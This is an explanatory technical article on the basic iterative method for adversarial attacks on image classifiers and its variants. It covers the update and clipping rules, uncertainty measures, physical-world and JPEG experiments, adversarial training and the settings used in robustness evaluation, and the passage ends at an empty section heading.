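# The basic iterative method for attacking image classifiers, and its loss-based and uncertainty-based variants

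## Background: image classifiers, small perturbations and model uncertainty

The basic iterative method (BIM) alters an image so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, misclassifies it. The method repeatedly shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's error, while keeping each pixel within a set distance of its original value. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced BIM as an extension of an older attack that makes the whole change in one step. Later variants keep the loop. Most try to raise the classifier's error, some try to raise its uncertainty, and others try to raise both at once.

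People mostly run such attacks against models they have built or want to evaluate. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the main reason is to test a system against a worst-case adversary and check whether a proposed defence works. The other main use of BIM and its relatives is to generate training data for models meant to resist attack. Criminals may rely on cruder methods. NIST cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing webpages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial ones, made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by running an optimisation. This single case doesn't establish what attackers do elsewhere.

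### From pixels to a loss

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test set, is 28 by 28 greyscale values, or 784 numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 32 by 32 with three colour channels, or 3,072. (Papers often call each of these numbers a pixel, although strictly a colour pixel has three of them.) From these numbers the network computes one raw score per class, the logits, and a function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

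pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The model predicts the class with the highest probability.

The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, You and Lee (2025) write it as −Σ yᵢ log pᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. The terms for the other classes are zero, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is.

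Training lowers this loss by adjusting the network's weights. The MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) present an attack as the same kind of optimization problem, except that the attacker holds the weights fixed and looks for a small change δ to the image that makes the loss as large as possible.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for each pixel, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. To raise the loss, an attack can therefore brighten the pixels with positive entries and darken those with negative ones. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one backward pass. It starts at the logits, where the gradient is the probabilities minus the true label (−0.335, 0.245 and 0.090 in the example, if the first class is true), and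 applies the chain rule layer by layer back to the pixels. The gradient describes the loss at the present image, so it is a reliable guide only for small changes.

### Adversarial examples, budgets and rates

NIST defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that stays similar to the original but alters the model's prediction to suit the attacker. In practice, usage is a bit looser. Kurakin and colleagues point out that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification, but they call every image the methods produce "adversarial", including those the model still classifies correctly.

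Researchers usually measure how similar the original and perturbed images are with one of two norms of the perturbation δ. The L∞ norm, max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm, √(Σ δᵢ²), is the Euclidean distance between the two images. The tester picks a norm and a perturbation budget ε, and the attack may use any δ whose norm is at most ε.

The two norms permit different changes. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists the budgets used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant models, as 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These figures assume pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 produces an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An attacker with the L2 budget could instead change a single value by half its range,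 about sixteen times the L∞ limit.

A model's resistance to perturbations limited in the L2 norm does not guarantee resistance to those limited in the L∞ norm, or vice versa. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye, Papernot and colleagues (2019) explain how this affects the testing of defences. If a defence claims to withstand L2 perturbations up to 1.5, an attack that succeeds under an L∞ limit of 0.1 is useful research, but it does not disprove the claim.

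Budgets also depend on the scale of the pixels. Kurakin and colleagues use pixel values from 0 to 255 and keep ε to 16 or less in most of their experiments, because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. An ε of 16 is equivalent to 0.063 on a 0-to-1 scale. Early work on MNIST used 0.25, four times as much, because the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them after the change.

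An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong class chosen by the attacker. A targeted attack can do this by lowering the loss for the chosen class instead of raising the loss for the true one. ImageNet has so many classes that an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another, so Kurakin and colleagues also targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability.

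All the attacks described here need the gradient, so they assume white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the full model, including its architecture and weights. NIST calls this a very strong assumption. It is more realistic for a developer testing their own model than for most intruders.

Success rate and robust accuracy both measure the outcome of an attack. The success rate is the share of initially correctly classified images that the attack makes the model misclassify. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples*, likewise exclude images that their models already got wrong, since an attacker would have no reason to alter them. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Papers on defences tend to prefer robust accuracy and to report it next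 to clean accuracy, the accuracy with no attack, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) does. Because the denominators differ, a success rate of 80% means a robust accuracy of 20% only if the model classified every test image correctly before the attack.

### The fast gradient sign method

The one-step attack that BIM extends is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With x for the original image, y for its true class and L for the loss, the altered image is

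x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, up or down, regardless of the size of its gradient entry. Under an L∞ limit, this is the best possible step if the loss is linear near the image.

Suppose it is, and write g for the gradient. Then a change δ raises the loss by g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … , one term per pixel. The L∞ limit restricts each pixel separately, so the attacker can maximise each term without giving anything up on the others: move pixel i by +ε if gᵢ is positive and by −ε if it is negative. The loss rises by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …), and no other change within the budget can beat that. Take three pixels with gradient entries of 3, −0.5 and 0.1, and a budget of 0.1. The sign step raises the loss by 0.36. A step along the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest entry just reaches the limit, raises it by 0.31, because it leaves most of the allowance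 on the two weaker pixels unused. (Under an L2 limit the pixels draw on a common allowance, and there the best step does follow the gradient itself.)

In a linear model with n weights of average magnitude m, the sign step shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of input values, even though no single value changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that in a large enough image, many invisible changes can together change the classification. A 224-by-224 colour image has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit.

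The attack worked in their experiments. On the task of distinguishing 3s and 7s, a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate of logistic regression, for which the linear argument is exact, from 1.6% to 99%. With the same budget, a simple softmax classifier had an error rate of 99.9% on the full MNIST test set. A maxout network, a deeper model, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

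Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to another along a line through an image. An image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the network switched pieces significantly more often in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This result is hard to reconcile with the linear explanation. It counts less against FGSM as an attack, which can succeed whenever the loss is high enough at the end of the step, even if the loss does not change linearly along the way.

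But a bent path limits how much a single step can achieve. Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a widely used classifier. Even the smallest budget cut accuracy by half. Raising ε then made little difference until it reached 32 out of 255. From there, accuracy fell slowly towards zero at 128, by which point the noise had made the pictures unrecognisable to people as well. FGSM uses its entire budget in one step, based only on the gradient at the starting image. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues strongly discourage using it for either attack or defence. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) still uses it as a low-compute baseline and describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as the stronger reference. Under an L∞ limit, PGD is the same loop as BIM, usually started at a random point within the budget.

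### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues also used FGSM for defence. They trained a maxout network on a loss that gave equal weight to clean images and their FGSM versions, and they regenerated the FGSM versions as the model changed. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the kind of noise.

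The general form of this adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues write it, is a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights. Each round of training takes a batch of images, searches for the worst perturbation of each within the budget, and updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. An attack such as BIM can perform this search, but a weak search can leave a model that only looks robust. You and Lee describe how training on one-step attacks often ends in "catastrophic overfitting", where the model resists the attack it trained on but loses its resistance to PGD. The 17.9% above is an error rate under FGSM, so it doesn't show whether the model resists iterative attacks. Stronger searches take more computing time, and according to NIST, adversarial training also usually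 lowers accuracy on clean images.

### Measuring what the model is unsure of

Some variants of BIM increase a measure of uncertainty instead of the loss, so that measure must be differentiable. Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. The training data did not determine the model's weights well enough to settle the prediction for a given input, and more data could help. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the example of a coin flip, where even a perfect model can do no better than assign heads and tails equal probability. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending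 on the class of model and the features it uses.

The most direct measure of uncertainty is predictive entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. It does not distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty. An MNIST digit that could be either a 1 or a 7 has high entropy, and an image unlike anything in the training set may have high entropy too.

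Separating them takes more than one prediction per image. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network, and a common trick, Monte Carlo dropout, leaves it on at test time. Each pass through the network then uses a slightly different set of units and gives slightly different probabilities. If the passes disagree, the model's answer depends on which of its parts happen to be active, and that serves as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Tuna and colleagues turn the disagreement into a number, the dropout variance U, in four steps:

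1. Run T passes on the image and record the probability pₜ(c) of each class c in each pass t. They use T = 50.
2. Average over the passes to get a mean p̄(c) for each class.
3. Compute each class's variance, (1/T) Σₜ (pₜ(c) − p̄(c))².
4. Average these variances over the C classes.

In one line, U = (1/C) Σ_c (1/T) Σₜ (pₜ(c) − p̄(c))².

Suppose there are two classes, and four passes give the first class probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.75. The mean is 0.85, and the squared deviations from it average 0.00625. The second class's probabilities are one minus these, so its variance is the same and U is 0.00625. Passes of 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.025, four times as high. The table also includes a case where all four passes return 0.5. For each case it gives the mutual information, which is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the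 separate passes, and is a more principled measure of epistemic uncertainty.

| First-class probability in four passes | Dropout variance | Predictive entropy (natural log) | Mutual information (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.75 | 0.00625 | 0.423 | 0.026 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.693 | 0.051 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

Predictive entropy cannot tell the last two rows apart. Dropout variance can, because passes that agree on 0.5 have no variance at all.

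Smith and Gal admit that the variance is rather ad hoc, but defend it by showing that it matches the first term in a series expansion of mutual information, up to a constant factor. The variance tracks mutual information itself only loosely, since it quadruples between the first two rows while mutual information doubles, although both put the rows in the same order. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts a per-class variance partly to avoid the faults of mutual information, one of which is that it does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance.

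The scale of dropout variance depends on the number of classes. If the second row's disagreement were between two classes out of ten, and the other eight had probability zero in every pass, the average over classes would drop from 0.025 to 0.005. Gillis and Trappenberg report that Monte Carlo dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data, because all its passes are variations on a single trained network. They also report that the result changes with the dropout rate. An attack that raises dropout variance therefore raises an estimate that may only roughly track the model's epistemic uncertainty about the altered image.

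## How the attack changes an image step by step

Where FGSM spends its whole budget in one step, BIM moves the pixels a little, computes a new gradient at the altered image, and moves them again. With α for the step size and x, y and L as in the FGSM formula, the attack starts from x₀ = x and repeats

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₙ, y)) )

Clip is a function that brings every pixel back within the budget. Kurakin and colleagues, whose pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, define it pixel by pixel. If v is the image just after the step, pixel i becomes

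min{ 255, xᵢ + ε, max{ 0, xᵢ − ε, vᵢ } }

The inner part keeps the pixel from falling below 0 or below xᵢ − ε, and the outer part keeps it from rising above 255 or above xᵢ + ε. One iteration then goes as follows:

1. Run the current image xₙ through the classifier and compute the loss for the true class.
2. Backpropagate to get the gradient at xₙ, one entry per pixel.
3. Add α to every pixel with a positive entry, subtract α from every pixel with a negative one, and leave the rest alone.
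4. Clip each pixel to its allowed range.

With a budget of 10 and steps of 4, a pixel that starts at 128 moves to 132 and then 136 if its gradient entry stays positive. The third step would take it to 140, but the clip cuts this to 138. A pixel that starts at 250 can go no higher than 255, even though the budget alone would allow 260.

Each step computes the gradient at the current image but clips the result to within ε of the original image. If it clipped around the previous image instead, each step would stay within ε of the last, but the total change could keep growing. Each iteration needs one forward and one backward pass, the same as a whole FGSM attack, so a run of 20 iterations takes about 20 times as much computation.

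### Clipping and projection

Projecting a point v onto a set means replacing it with the nearest point in the set. The images within an L∞ budget form a box, with a separate interval for each pixel. The squared distance from v to an image z in the box is the sum of (zᵢ − vᵢ)² over the pixels. Because each pixel's interval is independent of the other pixels, one can minimise each term separately, by keeping vᵢ if it lies inside its interval and otherwise moving it to the nearer end. Clipping does exactly this, so it is the same as projecting onto the box. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) states the same identity for the clipping formula above.

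Under an L2 budget, per-pixel clipping and projection give different results. Suppose the perturbation is (6, 8), with norm 10, and the budget is 5. Projection shrinks the whole perturbation to (3, 4). Clipping each pixel at 5 would give (5, 5), whose norm of about 7.1 exceeds the budget.

Sources disagree on whether BIM and PGD differ in more than their starting point. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which popularised PGD, describes the multi-step version of FGSM as "essentially projected gradient descent" on the negative loss and credits it to Kurakin and colleagues. Two widely used attack libraries match this description. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* gives PGD without a random start as another name for BIM, and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the same parameters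 for both, plus a switch in PGD for a random initial perturbation. But Tuna and colleagues write that PGD projects the image back "instead of clipping", and *TabAttackBench* (2025) describes BIM as PGD without a random start "or explicit projection steps". Under an L∞ budget, clipping and projection are the same operation. If a results table has separate rows for BIM and PGD, the gap between them must therefore come from the starting point or from settings such as the step size.

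Some printed formulas for these attacks are misleading if taken literally. Tuna and colleagues write the BIM update as x + Clip(α · sign(…)), which clips only the step and adds it to the original image x. Coded this way, the steps would never accumulate. Replacing x with xₙ fixes that, but the clip still wouldn't limit the total change. A step of 2 is within a limit of 10, so it would never be clipped, and ten such steps could move a pixel by 20. The clip has to apply to the whole updated image. This is probably a notation error, since they describe ε as clipping "the result" in the accompanying text. The PGD formula in the 2017 paper has a smaller error: it takes the gradient at x rather than at the current image. Coded literally, every step would use the signs of the first gradient, and a long enough run would end at the FGSM image.

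### A two-pixel example

Consider an image with two pixels and a classifier with two classes. Write a and b for the changes to the pixels, and suppose the true class's logit exceeds the other class's by

lead = 3 − 0.2a − 0.6b + 0.075b²

The model misclassifies the image once the lead drops below zero. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−lead)), which rises whenever the lead falls, so the attack moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the lead. The budget is 10, the step size is 2, and both pixels start far enough from 0 and 255 that those limits don't matter.

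Raising a by one grey level always lowers the lead by 0.2. As b rises, the lead changes at a rate of −0.6 + 0.15b, so raising b helps the attack up to b = 4 and hurts it afterwards.

At the original image both rates are negative, and FGSM therefore jumps to (10, 10). If the rates had stayed constant, the lead there would be −5. It is actually 2.5, hardly lower than the initial 3, and the attack fails. BIM checks the rates again after every step:

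| Step | (a, b) | Rate for b | Lead | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −0.6 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 2) | −0.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | (4, 4) | 0 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| 3 | (6, 4) | 0 | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| 4 | (8, 4) | 0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| 5 | (10, 4) | 0 | −0.2 | 10.8 |

BIM succeeds at step five. A sixth step would move the perturbation to (12, 4), and clipping would return it to (10, 4). Both attacks end with an L∞ norm of 10, but BIM's L2 norm is 10.8, compared with 14.1 for FGSM, because b stopped well short of its limit. Kurakin and colleagues observed the same effect on real images, where the iterative methods do not always end at a point on the edge of the budget.

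In this example, b stays at 4 because its rate is exactly zero there. In a real network, a pixel would more often overshoot and move back and forth, because the sign step has the same length however small the gradient is. Tao and colleagues point out that sign steps can fail to converge even on simple convex problems.

BIM does not always beat FGSM. It follows the local slope, so if the lead rose slightly before falling steeply, BIM could get stuck before the rise while FGSM jumped over it. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe the loop as greedy for this reason and warn that it can settle in poor local maxima of the loss.

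### The original experiments on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues tested BIM on the same 50,000 ImageNet images and Inception v3 classifier as FGSM. They set α to 1, so each pixel moved by one grey level per step, and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations, which gives 5 for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8, 20 for ε = 16 and 36 for ε = 32. They chose this rule heuristically, to let a pixel reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable. The rule leaves few spare steps. At ε = 16, a pixel that moves the wrong way for its first two steps needs all the remaining 18 to reach the opposite edge.

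Their targeted version, the iterative least-likely-class method, lowers the loss for y_LL, the class with the lowest predicted probability on the original image:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₙ, y_LL)) )

Apart from the target class and the minus sign, everything is the same as in BIM.

The original paper only plots the results, but *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives numbers for the same attacks and settings. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent. Without an attack, accuracy was about 78%.

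| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| One step towards the least-likely class | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Iterative least-likely class | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

FGSM left the classifier with between 31% and 37% accuracy over budgets from 2 to 32, so BIM's advantage was modest. BIM did better than FGSM only while ε was below about 48. Above that, a larger budget did not improve BIM further, and FGSM overtook it simply by adding more noise.

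Repetition made a far bigger difference when the target was the least-likely class. With a budget of 16, one step left 29.5% of images correctly classified, and twenty steps left 0.7%. These figures count any wrong answer as a success, so they do not measure how many images ended up in the chosen class.

BIM's plateau near 26% seems to come from that early set-up rather than from the method. Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with the same budget of 16 and only 10 steps, using 1,000 images that the model had classified correctly. BIM succeeded on 100% of them and FGSM on 72.3%. In the 2016 experiment, BIM's comparable success rate was roughly 67%, after allowing for images the model already got wrong. Step size does not explain the gap, because when Dong and colleagues also used steps of one grey level, BIM still reached 100% at small budgets, while FGSM's success rate fell at large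 ones. Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, found much the same, with BIM at ε = 15 cutting Inception v3's accuracy to 1.6%. The 2016 figures should therefore not serve as an estimate of BIM's strength.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* also shows why defences need testing with iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 model on adversarial examples from the one-step least-likely-class method. At ε = 16, the model kept 73.9% accuracy against that attack, but only 23.2% against BIM and 1.5% against the iterative least-likely-class method. An ordinary model did about as well against both iterative attacks. Training on iterative examples took a lot of computation and they found no benefit from it, although they suspected that much larger models might be needed.

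A model trained on FGSM examples classified 87.0% of images correctly under an FGSM attack with ε = 16, but only 76.6% of clean images. Kurakin and colleagues call this effect "label leaking". FGSM uses the true label to build its perturbation, and the pattern is so regular that the model can learn to recover the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack, presumably because its perturbations are less predictable. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against using FGSM with the true label to measure robustness.

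### Printing and photographing the images

All these tests feed the altered pixels straight into the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether the attacks still worked through a camera, where an attacker cannot control each pixel the classifier receives. They printed clean and adversarial images side by side on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone under normal indoor lighting. A program used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photo and crop out the images. They discarded any photo in which the program missed a corner, typically losing 3% to 6% of the images. They did not try to adapt the attacks to the camera.

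The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the model classifies correctly again after someone prints and photographs them. An adversarial image is successful if the model classified the image correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The same definition works for any other transformation, such as blurring.

Each combination of attack and budget had its own 102 images. In the average case, these were a random sample. In the "prefiltered" case, Kurakin and colleagues chose images on which the attack had already worked digitally, with the model at least 80% confident in its wrong answer. This imitates an attacker who tries out images on a computer and prints only the best. The results for ε = 16 were:

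| Attack | Accuracy on digital images, average case | Accuracy on photos, average case | Destruction rate, average case | Destruction rate, prefiltered case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely-class method was by far the strongest attack on digital images but the weakest on photos, while FGSM lost almost none of its effectiveness. Some of the remaining errors come from the photography itself, which lowered accuracy on clean images by 5 to 9 percentage points.

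Each average-case destruction rate at ε = 16 is based only on the images where the attack had fooled the classifier, about 50 for FGSM and BIM and about 80 for the least-likely-class method. With samples this small, chance alone could shift the rates by ten points or so. The differences at ε = 16 are too large for chance to explain. At ε = 4, however, photographing the images undid 46.7% of FGSM's successes and 52.4% of BIM's, a difference that chance could explain.

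Kurakin and colleagues attribute the order to the iterative methods' finer patterns, which printing and photographing an image are more likely to destroy than coarse ones. The two-pixel example has the same weakness. BIM's success at (10, 4) depends on b being close to 4, and an error of two grey levels in b, in either direction, raises the lead from −0.2 to 0.1 and restores the correct answer.

The prefiltered case supports this reading. Confident mistakes were harder to undo for FGSM, as one would expect, but easier for the iterative methods. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations", meaning many pixel values that work only in combination. At ε = 2, the model correctly classified 93.1% of the photographed confident least-likely-class examples and 92.2% of the clean photos, so the attack had no measurable effect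 left.

The size of the perturbations may also explain part of the difference. FGSM's own destruction rate rose from 12.5% at ε = 16 to 61.1% at ε = 2, so smaller perturbations are more fragile even when the method is the same. The iterative methods' perturbations are smaller overall than FGSM's at the same ε, because they leave some pixels short of the limit. Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks at equal ε rather than equal L2 norm, so their experiment can't separate the effect of fineness from that of size.

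Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on a small scale in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, using newer equipment and ResNet-50, another common classifier. The model recognised five of the six original images both on screen and in print. After a 12-step PGD attack, it recognised none of the six on screen at any budget from 2 to 16. In photos of the printed versions, it recognised three, or two at the largest budget. Six images are too few to estimate a rate, but the effect is in the same direction as in the 2016 result.

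Fine perturbations also carry over less well to other models. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues tested images that fooled one Inception v3 network at ε = 16 on a second one, trained from a different random starting point. The second network misclassified 56% of the FGSM images, 46% of the BIM images and 13% of the least-likely-class images. They suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the network they target. Dong and colleagues found that BIM's success against other models gradually fell as they raised the number of steps from 1 to 10. They countered this with momentum, which updates the image using the sign of a running sum of past gradients instead of the sign of the current gradient. For images made to fool Inception v3, momentum raised the success rate against Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, and the attack still fooled Inception v3 every time.

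### Blur, noise and JPEG compression

Printing and photographing distort an image in several ways at once. To see which distortions matter, Kurakin and colleagues applied simpler transformations one at a time to 1,000 images attacked with ε = 16. Changes in brightness and contrast had little effect, with destruction rates below 5% for FGSM and BIM and below 20% for the least-likely class method. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more of the attacks, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods, though no transformation destroyed every attack. FGSM attacks again survived most often, and least-likely class attacks least often.

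This fits how the transformations affect a fine pattern. Changing the brightness shifts all pixels together and mostly preserves the differences between neighbours, whereas blurring averages those differences away. JPEG divides the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, expresses each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely because people barely notice them.

Compression therefore looked like a simple defence. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) found that it often restored much of the accuracy lost to small FGSM perturbations, but was not enough against larger ones. Aydemir and colleagues extended the test to BIM, using 1,000 images and several compression strengths. They measured strength as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where a lower number means heavier compression. The table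 gives Inception v3's accuracy.

| Attack | No compression | 31 dB | 28 dB | 25 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 24.4% | 26.0% | 31.9% | 45.7% |
| FGSM, ε = 20 | 26.6% | 28.3% | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| BIM, ε = 15 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 22.9% | 45.2% |

BIM was by far the strongest attack without compression and under the lightest compression setting, but it lost its lead at 25 dB. The attacks used different perturbation budgets, which complicates the comparison. However, BIM's budget was between the two used for FGSM, and BIM lost more of its effect than FGSM did at either budget.

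A tester who saves adversarial images as JPEGs before scoring them measures a weaker attack than the one they ran. Kurakin and colleagues used PNG files, which preserve every pixel value. They also changed pixels in steps of whole grey levels, which avoided the rounding that fractional steps generally undergo when an image is saved.

### Attacks that allow for the distortion

In all the tests so far, the attack did not account for what would happen to the image afterwards. For this reason, Kurakin and colleagues described their photo results as a lower bound and expected an attack that modelled the camera to do better.

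At each step, Xu and colleagues printed the current image, photographed it and computed the loss on the photo. They couldn't backpropagate through the printer and camera, so they applied the photo's gradient to the digital image as if printing and photographing had changed nothing. This approximation is crude, but the update uses only the sign of the gradient, and brightening a pixel in the file usually brightens it in the photo too. The model recognised none of the six printed images at any budget of 4 or more, but it still recognised three of the six on screen. A perturbation works less well outside the medium it was tuned for, whether that is print or screen.

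In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues made perturbations that withstand many kinds of distortion. At every step, they drew random transformations, including rotations, rescaling, shifts, brightness changes and added noise, and followed the average gradient over them. They gave each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures a random target class. On average, Inception v3 chose the target under 96.4% of new random transformations. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial surface pattern, and the model classified it as a rifle in 82 of 100 photos from various angles. Adversarial examples are therefore not inherently fragile, though those made by the plain loop are. Athalye and colleagues report that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. They also replaced the fixed L∞ budget with a penalty on visible change, so their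 success rates are not comparable with those for BIM at ε = 16.

An attacker can allow for compression in a similar way, though this doesn't always work as well. *DRIFT* (2026) tests adversarial patches, which heavily change a small area of the image, against models that control robots from camera images. JPEG compression at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%. Including the compression in the PGD loop raised the rate to 28.7%, still well below its level without the defence.

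## Setting the starting point, step size and stopping rule

The update rule leaves open where the loop starts, how far each step moves and when the loop ends. These settings can matter as much as ε. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) changed only the step size of an attack on one CIFAR-10 model, and the model's robust accuracy fell from 17.0% to 4.4%.

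### Random starts and restarts

BIM starts at the original image x. PGD usually starts at x₀ = x + u, where the attacker draws u's entry for each pixel at random between −ε and ε. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) uses a uniform draw, so every change in that range is equally likely.

On a model without randomness, BIM follows the same path every time, so repeating it gives the same result. A random start can change the result. Suppose that only one pixel matters, the budget lets it change by −10 to 10, and the gradient leads to a misclassification only from changes above 6. From any lower change, it leads to a peak in the loss where the image is still classified correctly. BIM always fails here because it starts from the original image, where the change is 0. A uniformly random start lands above 6 with a probability of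 4/20, or 20%. The probability that at least one start does so is 67% with five starts and 99% with twenty.

In practice, the starting point seems to have little effect on the final loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers, but the end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does, though they could not rule out isolated ones.

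Restarts can still change the result, because a small difference in loss decides whether the attack succeeds on an image near the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes class. The table gives the robust accuracy of their adversarially trained MNIST model at ε = 0.3.

| Steps per run | Random starts | Total steps per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
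| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Using twenty starting points lowered accuracy by about 2.5 to 3 percentage points, and longer runs lowered it by a little over one point, so neither could substitute for the other. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness.

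When an attack is run from several starting points, an image counts as correctly classified only if every run fails to fool the model. *ME-Net* (2019) uses this rule in a test on CIFAR-10. At one of the step sizes tried, extra restarts lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model from 43.8% to 41.9%.

The rule is unfair to models that make random choices when they classify. If such a model classifies an unaltered image correctly 99% of the time, it has only an 82% chance of doing so twenty times in a row. Twenty attacks that had no effect would therefore appear to succeed on 18% of such images. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), which proposes a randomised model, avoids this by estimating the probability of a correct prediction instead of counting any single error as a successful attack.

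A random start also adds noise before the first step. The average squared change per value is ε²/3, so the L2 norm of the noise is about ε√(n/3) for an image with n values. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 this is roughly 1.0, compared with a maximum of 1.74. The noise doesn't matter to a tester who only wants to know whether an adversarial example exists within the budget, but one who wants a small perturbation should start at the image itself.

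### Whether a pixel can reach the edge

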